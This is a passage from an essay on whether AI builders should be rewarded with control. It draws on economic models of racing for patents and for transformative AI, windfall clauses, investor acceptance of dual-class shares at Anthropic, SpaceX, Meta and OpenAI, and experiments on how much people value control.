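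Nozick thought that a private company could acquire something like a government's power without violating anyone's rights. He imagined firms that sell protection, one of which grows until it dominates its territory and stops outsiders from using methods it considers unreliable to enforce their own rights. In his view, the firm would have to compensate those outsiders, normally by protecting them too. It would gain no right to do more than protect people from force, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts. A founder who reached a similar position through AI would be allowed to run a night-watchman state, but not to use the AI to decide how anyone in it should live.

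## The objection that control is a dangerous prize

Cohen asked whether builders could fairly demand a reward for work they might have done anyway. People who worry about AI catastrophe accept that the promise of control would draw money and talent into AI, but they think it would draw in too much, too fast. Only one builder can have the final say over the first transformative AI, so several companies would race to be that builder.

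### Races for a patent

Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s by modelling inventors who compete for a patent. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) imagined identical firms that each pay for a chance to finish first and take the whole prize. A firm that spends more improves its own chances partly by lowering its rivals', and it ignores their loss. Each firm therefore spends more than would be best for the group, and too many firms enter. In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) also found that competition can make research faster than is good for society.

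The excess effort comes from the gap between what the winner and the loser get. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) gives a two-firm example in which the winner gets 0.23, the loser gets nothing, and each firm puts in almost twice the effort that would maximise their combined profits. If the loser can copy the invention at once, so that both get 0.23, each firm puts in too little effort because it would rather let the other do the work. Doraszelski calculated that a planner could correct the overspending by cutting the winner's prize to about 0.11. Leaving the prize at 0.23 and paying the loser about 0.19 would also work.

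These examples count only the firms' own gains. Doraszelski cites a study of 17 industrial innovations in which the median return to society was 56 percent a year, compared with 25 percent for the innovator. If AI is similar, a race that wastes the companies' money could still be good for everyone else. But the examples also leave out any chance that rushing causes a disaster.

### Trading safety for speed

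*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the winner's AI may cause a disaster. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the other teams' safety levels.

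Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *e*, but only if the AI works, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cost is *ε*/*n*, because the team would have won one time in *n* anyway and has now made those wins more dangerous. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

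*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams and *µ* at 0.8, *s* = 0.4/*e*. The payoffs in this example are invented. A safe AI gives each team 60 units of benefit, whoever builds it, through cured diseases and cheaper goods, and the winner earns another 40 in profit. Control over the AI's aims is worth a further 100. Enmity is the fraction of the winner's payoff that the loser misses.

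| What the teams compete for | Winner gets | Loser gets | Enmity | Safety each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit only | 100 | 60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Profit and sole control | 200 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 43% |
| Profit and sole control, which the winner uses against the loser | 200 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 56% |
| Profit, with control shared equally | 150 | 110 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0% |

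Sole control doubles the winner's payoff, but competing for it leaves the teams worse off on average. Once the chance of disaster is included, each team can expect 80 units when they compete only for profit and about 74 when they also compete for control. Bystanders, who receive only the 60 units of shared benefit, lose much more. They are supposed to gain from the builders' control under the incentive argument, but here the offer of control reduces their expected gain from 60 units to about 34.

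Sharing control gives the two teams the same total as sole control, 260 units, but gives neither a reason to cut corners. This assumes that half the control is worth half as much as full control, which a founder who wants to be in charge may well deny.

The two zeros in the table are too optimistic. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know how capable they are. If both teams in the example could see each other's capability, the chance of disaster would be 42 percent with profit only, 62 percent with sole control and 30 percent with shared control, so sole control would still be by far the most dangerous. These figures may be more realistic than the table's, because AI companies publish test scores and watch one another closely.

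Enmity can come from fear as well as greed. A founder who fears what a rival would do with transformative AI also has a high *e*, and in the model cuts safety just as far as a founder who wants to rule the world. That fear is more reasonable if the rival would get sole control by winning. So giving the winner control creates some of the danger that founders cite as their reason for wanting control.

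### How the size of the prize changes the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a more detailed model of three labs during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe wipes out all three labs. In the main scenario, racing labs put half their computing power into research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If they instead followed a common rule that maximised their own joint payoff, the takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 percent.

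In that scenario the prize is half of the industry's final value, and the labs keep the other half whoever wins. Gan then varied the prize's share. When it is a quarter, the labs put only 8 percent of their computing power into research, and the risk falls to 49 percent. When it is three quarters, they put 95 percent into research, everything they don't reserve for safety, and the risk rises to 81 percent.

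These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the market's reward for speed so that the labs would race at the assumed pace. If the risk starts at 25 percent instead, the contest for the prize accounts for 44 percent of the extra danger from racing, down from 65 percent. Most of the rest arises because each lab ignores the harm its speed could do to the others. A smaller prize would therefore help less if AI turned out to be safer than the main scenario assumes.

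Requiring more safety work only partly substitutes for a smaller prize. When Gan raised the share of computing power that every lab devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs took the extra computing power from their customers and also sped up their research. The risk fell only to 54 percent.

Fear of disaster can also restrain the racers without any change in the prize. In a model with two firms, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, found that a firm keeps going as long as further progress would raise its future profits by a larger percentage than the risk of disaster it adds. If another month's work would raise profits by 3 percent and carry a 2 percent risk, the firm keeps going. At a 4 percent risk it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. A prize that raised the gain to 6 percent would keep it going despite the 4 percent risk. When asked in January 2026 whether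 he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down and speed up again as they watch each other. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high enough, self-interest alone makes the leader wait for safety research to catch up. This restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. *Racing to the Precipice* found that information is dangerous, but its teams choose their safety level only once, while these firms can respond to what they see. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

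People may be less calculating than these firms. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player game in which falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices. A winner-take-all prize gives the player who is behind even more reason to gamble.

### If a rival would build it anyway

Competition also weakens the necessity premise. Suppose four equally capable companies would each take eight years, on average, to build transformative AI alone. If breakthroughs come at random, as in Loury's model, the first company will succeed after two years on average. If one dropped out, the average would rise to two years and eight months. Giving that company control to keep it in the race therefore brings the technology to the public eight months sooner, and probably less, because Loury found that firms spend more when they have fewer rivals.

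A company may even need a smaller reward to join a crowded race than an empty one. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that with enough competitors, firms race even when achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. The company still wants the prize, but its rivals have loosened the participation constraint by making it less attractive to stay out, so a much smaller prize would be enough.

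If all the capable companies refused to work without control, their refusal would be hard to keep up, because the first company to settle for profit would have the whole market to itself.

The necessity premise is much stronger for a single, very expensive project. Suppose a system costs 100 to build and will earn 150 in total. Two companies that split the market would earn 75 each and lose money, so at most one will build it. If only one company has the chips and researchers to do so, the AI won't be built if that company refuses. If several companies could build it, a government could let them compete for the project and choose the one that asked for the least control.

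A race can also shrink to one builder. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) shows that a follower may drop out even when its chances are almost as good as the leader's, unless it can jump ahead. The survivor's refusal would then matter a great deal, but by that stage the survivor would have done much of the work without a promise of control.

The racing objection is weakest in these cases, because a lone builder has nobody to race. Defenders of builders' control can answer both objections by pointing to a project with no rivals, but then they are asking the public to give control to a company that no competitor could restrain.

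### A careful builder among careless ones

The necessity premise also covers AI that would be built without the reward, but less well. A safety-minded founder might concede that someone else would build transformative AI, but argue that the public should still offer the reward so that a careful builder competes.

Gans (2025), in *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, doubted that such a builder could prevent the harm from profit-seeking firms' unrestricted products, even assuming that safe AGI products are possible and that some funders will accept lower profits to get them. Once the unrestricted products are on sale, competing hard enough to keep people from using them would be prohibitively expensive. The socially minded developer therefore has no reason to try to beat the other firms to AGI.

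The 2023 version of the paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, was more pessimistic. It held that such a developer has "neither the incentive nor ability" to limit the use of unrestricted products. If the obstacle is cost, as in the published version, a government with enough money might overcome it.

Gans's result weakens the case for making AI safe by finding builders who don't want the prize. If profit-seeking rivals remain, replacing one ambitious founder with a public-spirited one changes little. The result equally weakens the case for founders controlling their own companies as a defence against reckless competitors, because votes in one company don't restrain the others.

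Models of the race itself give somewhat more reason for hope. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn found that if one company can credibly commit to moving slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's main scenario, when one of the three labs almost stops its research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs.

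### Rewarding people who raised the risk

Some critics of Bostrom's open global investment model believe that founding or funding an AGI company has already made catastrophe more likely, and they don't want the model to reward its founders and early investors with vast wealth and extra influence over the future. One of these critics had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth about $1 billion, for fear of adding to the risk. Anthropic found the money elsewhere, so refusing to invest, like refusing to build, can achieve little.

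This objection is partly about fairness, and people who think the companies have made AI safer will reject that part. It is also about incentives, because if people grow rich and powerful by building something dangerous, others will learn to do the same. Defenders of the incentive argument can't easily dismiss this, since their own case depends on people responding to rewards.

Bostrom replied that financial rewards elsewhere in the economy have little to do with whether someone has raised or lowered the risk of catastrophe. He favoured a presumption against confiscating what people earned by investing time or money under the existing rules, and thought moral praise and blame might better recognise their conduct. Governments could also tax the largest fortunes more heavily, for instance by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on incomes above $1 trillion. Rates close to 100 percent would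 amount to confiscation, which his model rules out.

This is a reasonable defence of letting early investors keep most of their money. It is a weaker defence of letting founders keep control, because a tax takes part of a founder's fortune without reducing their voting power. Another participant in the debate suggested diluting early shareholders' stakes so that voting power didn't stay with a few of them.

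Liability could make the reward depend on how safely a company works. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that AI companies pay for certain harms even when they weren't negligent, with damages that multiply for each of eight warning signs, such as an AI that improves itself or deliberately deceives people. If each sign doubled the damages, a company would owe 32 times the basic amount in a case with five signs. Liability would work best at deterring accidents well short of catastrophe, since a large enough disaster would leave nobody able to sue or pay.

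### Shared control and delay

If the danger lies in one party having control, the obvious remedy is to share it, but Bostrom notes that many international organisations are slow and may not be able to run a competitive AGI project.

Some people could die because of the delay. In Gan's main scenario, the common rule lengthens the takeoff by more than four years. Someone with three years to live whom only the finished AI could cure would have a 25 percent chance under the race and none under the common rule. Younger and healthier people would have good reason to choose the common rule. Gan's calculation of the best pace includes only the labs' payoffs, so it doesn't show how long the public should be willing to wait.

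But sharing control needn't slow every decision. The parties could require broad agreement to train or release a more powerful system while letting any one of them halt it immediately. Bostrom has described his own model as having a "dual veto", since either the company or its host government could stop a project. A single founder with a permanent majority might decide faster, but in a dangerous race other people would want to delay many of those decisions.

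The more serious problem is that a faster rival outside the arrangement could overtake a cautious joint project, which might then have no say over transformative AI. MacAskill's plan for an international project addresses this by having member countries ban frontier training outside the project, but a country that didn't join could still race.

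## Whether investors will fund AI for profit without votes

A smaller prize would make the race safer, but if nobody would fund the work without the full prize, the AI would not be built. Investors should be the easiest builders to satisfy with money alone. Someone who put $8,300 into Anthropic at its offering price got 100 of roughly 18 billion shares. Even if every share carried one vote, those 100 votes would almost never decide anything. Many other people keep investing through pension and index funds, even though the fund managers do the voting and the savers have no control over the companies they own.

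Profit can also be a sufficient reward even when it is a small part of the value an innovation creates. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States captured about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

Nordhaus couldn't add up the gains from each invention, so he used figures on productivity, prices and profits for the whole economy outside farming. When a new technology cuts a company's costs, the company can pass on the saving or keep some of it as extra profit. He estimated that companies at first kept about 7 percent, and judged that this share then shrank by about 20 percent a year as competitors caught up. On those figures, an innovation worth 100 a year to society earns its owner 7 in the first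 year, 2.3 in the sixth and less than 1 in the eleventh. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005) added estimates for major industries and reached the same conclusion. The title refers to the idea that an alchemist who learned to make gold from lead would soon make gold cheap.

The 2.2 percent counts only profit above the normal return on capital, so it understates what investors earned in total. It is also an average, and some innovators kept far more. Some of the productivity growth in the data came from public research that no company had paid for. The shareholders of these companies generally had votes, so the estimate is evidence about how much profit investors need, but not about whether they would invest without control.

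The pattern may not hold for transformative AI either. Innovators kept so little because competitors copied them. A company with a lasting lead, or enough power to hold competitors back, could keep a much larger share. Nordhaus's estimate therefore gives some support to step 1 of the incentive argument, the claim that everyone gains, only while several companies can build similar systems.

### What Anthropic's shareholders agreed to

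Anthropic's listing in November 2026 is a more direct test, because the company offered profit rights with almost no control over the company. Investors paid $93.5 billion for Class A shares, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders. Including non-voting Class N shares, the total was $119.5 billion before fees, according to Anthropic. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that the price was above the company's initial range and valued it at $1.5 trillion. The shares then rose 17 percent, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

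The prospectus, which Lichtenberg quotes, warned these buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any ..." put to shareholders. The co-founders' Class F share keeps 50.1 percent of the vote no matter how many Class A shares the company issues.

The public's votes could matter in two situations. If the co-founders can't reach a majority on how to use the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven co-founders remain in the company that holds it. Even then, the public would elect only a minority of the board, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to elect the majority has no end date.

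Anthropic's shareholders gave up more than investors in an ordinary founder-controlled company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the directors also have a legal duty to weigh shareholders' returns against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The directors could therefore lawfully make some decisions that cost shareholders money, but investors still bid the price up.

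Seven technology companies paid as much for Class N shares, which have no ordinary votes, as the public paid for Class A shares. The two were likely to cost about the same even if investors value votes, because a Class A vote carried little power while the founders had a majority, and a Class N share generally turns into a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

The seven companies had other reasons to invest. All make chips or memory, or rent out computing power, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. A supplier may accept a modest return on its shares if the money comes back as orders. The companies may even have preferred shares without votes, because American merger rules require companies to notify regulators before large purchases of voting shares but not of non-voting ones. The public's purchase of Class A shares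 is clearer evidence, since most of those buyers had nothing to sell to Anthropic.

### Other companies and the wider market

Investors have accepted similar terms at other AI developers. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, raised more than $85 billion when it listed in June 2026. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reports that Elon Musk held about 42 percent of the profit rights and more than 80 percent of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has long held about 61 percent of the votes at Meta with roughly 13 percent of its shares. At OpenAI, a charitable foundation appoints the whole board.

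| Company | Who holds control | That party's share of the profit rights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Co-founders, with 50.1% of most votes; the trust elects most directors | About 9% for the co-founders, none for the trust |
| SpaceX | Musk, with more than 80% of votes | About 42% |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, with about 61% of votes | About 13% |
| OpenAI, after October 2025 | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all directors | About 26% |

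Shares with unequal votes have become common well beyond AI. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counted 9,343 American listings between 1980 and 2025, of which 10.3 percent had more than one class of share. In 2025, 41.1 percent of listings did, as did 15 of the 31 listings by technology companies. The largest companies are the most likely to list this way. Adams and Ferreira found that in 2025, as in 2020 to 2022, multi-class companies accounted for nearly 95 percent of the value of newly listed technology companies in their sample.

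Buyers of these shares have done well on average.

| Technology listings, 1980–2024 | Multi-class | Single-class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of companies | 309 | 3,025 |
| Average rise on the first day | 33.1% | 31.0% |
| Average return over three years | 42.7% | 19.7% |
| Compared with similar listed companies | 18.6 points better | 2.4 points worse |

The gap is much smaller outside technology, where multi-class companies trailed similar companies by 12.1 points and single-class companies did so by 13.8. Ritter's figures make it hard to argue that founders with extra votes have routinely cheated their shareholders, but they don't show that the extra votes caused the high returns. Founders of the most promising companies can insist on terms that other founders can't get. Mayer Brown, a law firm, describes a study by Aggarwal, Eldar, Hochberg and Litov that links the rise of multi-class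 listings to founders' growing bargaining power. *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2021), the study's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, adds that founder control is more likely at younger companies with more valuable patents. Adams and Ferreira reviewed the research on whether unequal votes raise or lower a company's value and judged it inconclusive.

Investors can earn high returns and still dislike the terms. If they expected founders to waste some of their money, they would have offered less for the shares at the start, and their later returns could still be high. The first-day figures are weak evidence on this point, because a company that had to compensate investors for weak votes might have sold its shares at an unusually low price. The average first-day rise was only 2 points higher for multi-class technology companies.

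Investors do complain about unequal voting rights. *Dual Class* (2025) describes an international group, the Investor Coalition for Equal Votes, that campaigns against unlimited use of shares with unequal votes and has published the voting policies of 31 of the world's largest investors. Business Insider calculated that about 68 percent of the votes cast by outside shareholders at Meta's 2019 annual meeting supported a proposal to replace Zuckerberg as chairman, but Zuckerberg's own votes defeated it. Investors would evidently like more control than they get, but the participation constraint requires only that they buy shares without it, and they do.

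*SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* (Tian 2026, with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld) goes further and argues that shareholders can be better off under a dominant founder. When millions of small shareholders each hold a few votes, a hired manager with no stake in the company may run it unchecked. When a founder holds a large stake and most of the votes, the person in control also shares in the company's gains and losses. The argument is sensible for Musk, who bears about 42 cents of every dollar SpaceX loses, but it fits Anthropic's trustees rather badly because they bear none of the company's losses.

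### What OpenAI's investors refused

OpenAI's investors gave up control and accepted a limit on their profits, so their later behaviour helps show how much each concession mattered to them. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it announced a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set a lower cap for later investors.

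The limit on returns didn't deter Microsoft, which invested $1 billion a few months later and much more in 2023. For about five years, sophisticated investors funded frontier AI even though they couldn't elect the board and their profits were capped.

Investors became less patient with OpenAI's structure as the sums grew. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, and Reuters reported that investors could take their money back or renegotiate the price if the company didn't change its structure and remove the cap on their returns within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. In *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve to Advance Our Mission* (2024), the company said that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale "need conventional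 equity and less structural bespokeness".

Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave a second reason in *Evolving OpenAI's Structure* (2025). Altman wrote that the cap had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many good AGI companies. This argument has some merit, because a cap on profits is most useful against a monopoly, and competition would spread much of the value to customers anyway, as in Nordhaus's data. But if competition made enormous profits unlikely, the cap would cost investors very little, and they would have had less reason to make its removal a condition. They may have thought the cap could still limit their returns, especially with lower multiples and a much higher starting price. Or they may have wanted shares they could value and sell easily.

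OpenAI's first restructuring plan would also have taken control away from the nonprofit. The company dropped that part in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. After the recapitalisation that October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and staff and other investors the remaining 47 percent. The foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove any of them. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's value grows more than tenfold over 15 years.

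Investors got rid of the profit cap but not the foundation's control, and SoftBank still paid the full amount. This suggests that they minded a limit on profit more than a lack of votes, which counts against the argument that builders should have control because investors insist on it.

There are two reasons for caution. The foundation and the company have nearly the same directors, including Altman, so investors may have expected the foundation to behave much like an ordinary board. Investors had also seen that they could influence the company without votes. When the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, they joined others in pressing for his return, and he was back within five days. They could threaten to withhold future funding, and a company that needs tens of billions of dollars cannot ignore that threat.

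### A promise to share extreme profits

OpenAI's cap took everything above a fixed multiple, but a gentler proposal would leave investors some of even the largest profits. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits large enough to be a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. One illustrative schedule takes nothing from profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that.

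Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a company makes $2 trillion in profit in a year. It would owe nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion, and $200 billion on the last $1 trillion. The total is $209 billion, a little over a tenth of its profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues argued that signing early would be cheap because profits on this scale are improbable. If a company has a 1 percent chance of earning the $2 trillion, the promise has an expected cost of about $2 billion, and in exchange the company may gain goodwill and face less pressure for harsher taxes. But if the chance rises to 50 percent, the expected cost is more than $100 billion. The incentive to escape the promise therefore grows as large profits become more likely, and OpenAI gave up its cap after its prospects had improved enormously. A windfall clause would need beneficiaries who could enforce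 it in court and resist pressure from new investors to give it up.

The clause might also make a race less dangerous by reducing what the winner gains over the losers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), by Paolo Bova, Jonas Emanuel Müller and Benjamin Harack, tests this in a model where companies can cut safety to finish sooner and choose whether to join the clause. In the model, joining benefits companies in a wide range of cases, and they join more often when the competition is more dangerous. They rarely want to withdraw, even after learning how capable their rivals are. These results are more encouraging than OpenAI's history, but the companies in the model don't face new investors who will fund them only if they drop the promise.

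Sharing profits reduces the danger much less when the companies are also racing for control. In the earlier two-team example, in which the winner got 40 units of profit and 100 units of value from sole control, the chance of disaster was 43 percent. If the winner had to give half of the profit to people outside both teams, the chance would fall only to 40 percent. Giving away all of it would lower the chance only to 36 percent, because the teams would still be competing for the 100 units of control. Splitting control equally, by contrast, removed the danger. A windfall clause is a promising way to spread the benefits of AI, but it would be a weak substitute for limiting the winner's control.

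### Backers who came before the proof

A defender of the necessity premise can fairly object that the buyers of November 2026 took much less risk than Anthropic's first backers. By then the company had several generations of successful products and billions of dollars in quarterly revenue. An investor in 2021 knew only the founders and their plans, and might have asked for more control.

Some early backers did get a say. Before the listing, Anthropic's board had seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Holders of voting preferred shares, the class that venture investors usually buy, elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. Ordinary shareholders elected two, and the trust could elect four. Under an earlier version of the charter, certain decisions needed approval from either 61 percent of the directors or the investors' director. Anthropic also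 disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

These rights gave investors a say and a way to intervene in an emergency, but not control of the company. They resemble the protection against insiders that investors needed in the worked funding example, and they fall well short of a right to choose an AI's values.

Other early backers accepted even less control. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that Amazon invested $8.0 billion between 2023 and 2025 through notes that were to convert into non-voting preferred shares. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested about $500 million in 2022, a year before Anthropic released Claude. Dario Amodei later told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that he had seen warning signs about FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, so he gave him non-voting shares and kept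 him off the board. Neither case is typical. Amazon sells computing power to Anthropic, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing his customers' money, so his investment is weak evidence of what careful investors would accept. But both cases show that a young AI company could raise large sums without giving votes in return.

According to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, the founders had no extra votes during these years either, and the company asked its existing shareholders to approve them only as the listing approached. Those shareholders had a strong reason to agree. Private investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, the listing valued it at $1.5 trillion, and a quarrel with the founders could have delayed the sale. Their consent shows that they preferred a listing on the founders' terms to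 the risk of having none, but it is weaker evidence of what they would have accepted in 2021.

Early backers provide only a small share of the money, which weakens the objection about them. Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million. Its listing raised about $117.6 billion before fees, more than 900 times as much. If transformative AI needs hundreds of billions of dollars for chips and data centres, most of the money will come from late investors, who have shown that they will invest without control. To raise the much smaller early sums, a company could offer a board seat or a veto that ends when the company lists.

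### What investors rely on in place of votes

Shareholders without votes can still put pressure on a company by selling their shares. A falling share price hurts a founder like Zuckerberg, who owns 13 percent of Meta, and makes it harder to pay staff in shares. In 2022, when Meta was spending more than $10 billion a year on virtual reality, its share price fell by almost two thirds. In October an investor, Brad Gerstner, published a letter asking the company to cut jobs and spend less. Gerstner could not outvote Zuckerberg, but two weeks later Meta announced that it would dismiss 11,000 people.

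Shareholders' threat to sell depends on finding a buyer. Anthropic's shareholders should not count on dividends, as Mowshowitz notes, so they have to earn their return by selling their shares. Each buyer without votes therefore relies on later buyers also having confidence in the founders and the trust.

Some founders also share investors' interest in profit less than others do. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold about 9 percent of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent of that, which would leave them a little under 2 percent between them. A decision that destroyed $10 billion of Anthropic's value would then cost the co-founders less than $200 million together, while the same loss at SpaceX would cost Musk about $4.2 billion. The co-founders may still want their charitable gifts to be as large as possible. But Anthropic's investors have less reason than SpaceX's to assume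 that the people in control will put profit first, and they still bought shares.

The law partly protects investors who have no votes. Directors and controlling shareholders can't simply transfer a company's assets to themselves, and securities law punishes them for misleading investors. Adams and Ferreira cite a warning by Bebchuk and Kastiel that founders will find it easier to benefit at outside investors' expense as the law relaxes its limits on controlling shareholders. If so, votes could become more valuable to investors, and the best response might be to restore those limits.

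Adams and Ferreira also found little sign that unequal votes keep chief executives in their jobs. Among founders who led their companies when the companies listed and later stepped down, those at multi-class companies left after 5.2 years on average, compared with 5.4 at single-class companies. But among companies that survived for seven years, 75 percent of founders at multi-class companies were still in charge, compared with 67 percent at single-class companies. Buyers of non-voting shares may be right to expect that a founder will leave eventually, but Anthropic's trust can stay in place indefinitely.

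These protections all concern money, and none requires investors or founders to decide what an AI does. Investors might accept control by a public body on similar terms if they trusted it to respect their profit rights. The Norwegian state owns 67 percent of the oil company Equinor, and private investors have been buying the rest since 2001. They know they can't outvote the government, but they rely on Norway's laws, a market where they can sell, and the state's interest in the dividends. A government that wanted private money for transformative AI would have to earn the same confidence, which would be harder for a new technology with unpredictable profits. It is less clear whether the founders and engineers would work for such a government.

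## Experiments and company data on wanting control for its own sake

A founder might turn down a well-paid job on a government AI project simply because someone else would make the final decisions. Aghion and Bolton included this motive in their model as the entrepreneur's private benefits, but they assumed those benefits without measuring them. Other economists have tried to measure how much people value control, by paying them to hand over decisions in laboratory experiments and by studying what founders give up to stay in charge. If founders value control highly, profit rights may not be enough to recruit them, even though they seem to be enough for most investors.

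### Paying to keep a decision

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) ran an experiment in which a boss and a subordinate were paired and one of them had to choose a project for both. The projects looked identical until someone did the work of finding out what each would pay, and the best project for the boss was not the best one for the subordinate. The boss started with the right to choose but could give it to the subordinate before the work began. Subordinates worked harder when they had that right, and in some versions of the game bosses would have earned more by giving it up. In those versions, they did so only about 40 percent of the time.

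The bosses seem to have disliked being overruled. A boss who had found the best project and then watched the subordinate choose a different one was less likely to delegate in the next round than a boss who earned the same amount without knowing what they had missed. The bosses were not simply underestimating their subordinates, because their guesses about how hard the subordinates would work were reasonable.

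The experiment also gives some support to the weaker version of the necessity premise, that builders would do worse work without control. People who held the decision right worked harder than was profitable for them. But between 30 and 50 percent of those without it did no work, although a little effort would almost always have been profitable. In an AI company, a few people have control and hundreds or thousands don't, so giving founders the final say could easily reduce total effort.

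In this game, bosses might keep control for several reasons, including regret and caution about risk. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed a two-part experiment to isolate the value of the right to decide. In the first part, each boss chose a project and an effort level, which set the chance of success. The boss also stated the least effort the subordinate would have to promise before the boss would hand over the decision. Because bosses set this minimum, they didn't have to guess how hard the subordinate would work.

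Suppose a boss who keeps control has a 60 percent chance of earning 200 points, and would delegate only if the subordinate's project offered at least an 80 percent chance of 175. At that minimum, the boss values keeping control and delegating equally. In the second part of the experiment, the boss sees the same two gambles as plain lotteries, with no decision to keep or delegate, and states the certain payment that would be as good as each. If the answers are 120 for the first and 140 for the second, being in charge must have been worth 20 points to the boss. Attitudes to risk can't explain the gap, because they affect the value of the lotteries in both parts.

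Most of Bartling and colleagues' subjects valued the right to decide for its own sake. On average, subjects valued the delegation lottery 16.7 percent more than the control lottery, the same gap as in the example.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) gave participants a simpler choice between betting on themselves to answer one quiz question correctly and betting on a partner to answer another. Participants first estimated the chance of each. If they had cared only about money, their estimates would have led them to bet on themselves 56.4 percent of the time. They did so 64.9 percent of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 percent of expected earnings to bet on themselves.

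With accurate estimates, people would have bet on themselves 50 percent of the time, so overconfidence explains part of their preference for doing so. Founders may likewise hold on to a company because they overrate their ability to run it. Those founders might give up control without extra pay after seeing better evidence.

People also varied widely around the average. In a 2012 working paper on the same experiment, with 108 participants and prizes of $20, Owens and colleagues calculated a consistent price of control for 69 people. By their more cautious method, 45 of the 69 would pay nothing, 18 would pay to keep control and 6 would pay to avoid it. The 18 gave up about $3 on average, when a typical bet was worth about $8.

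### Autonomy and power over others

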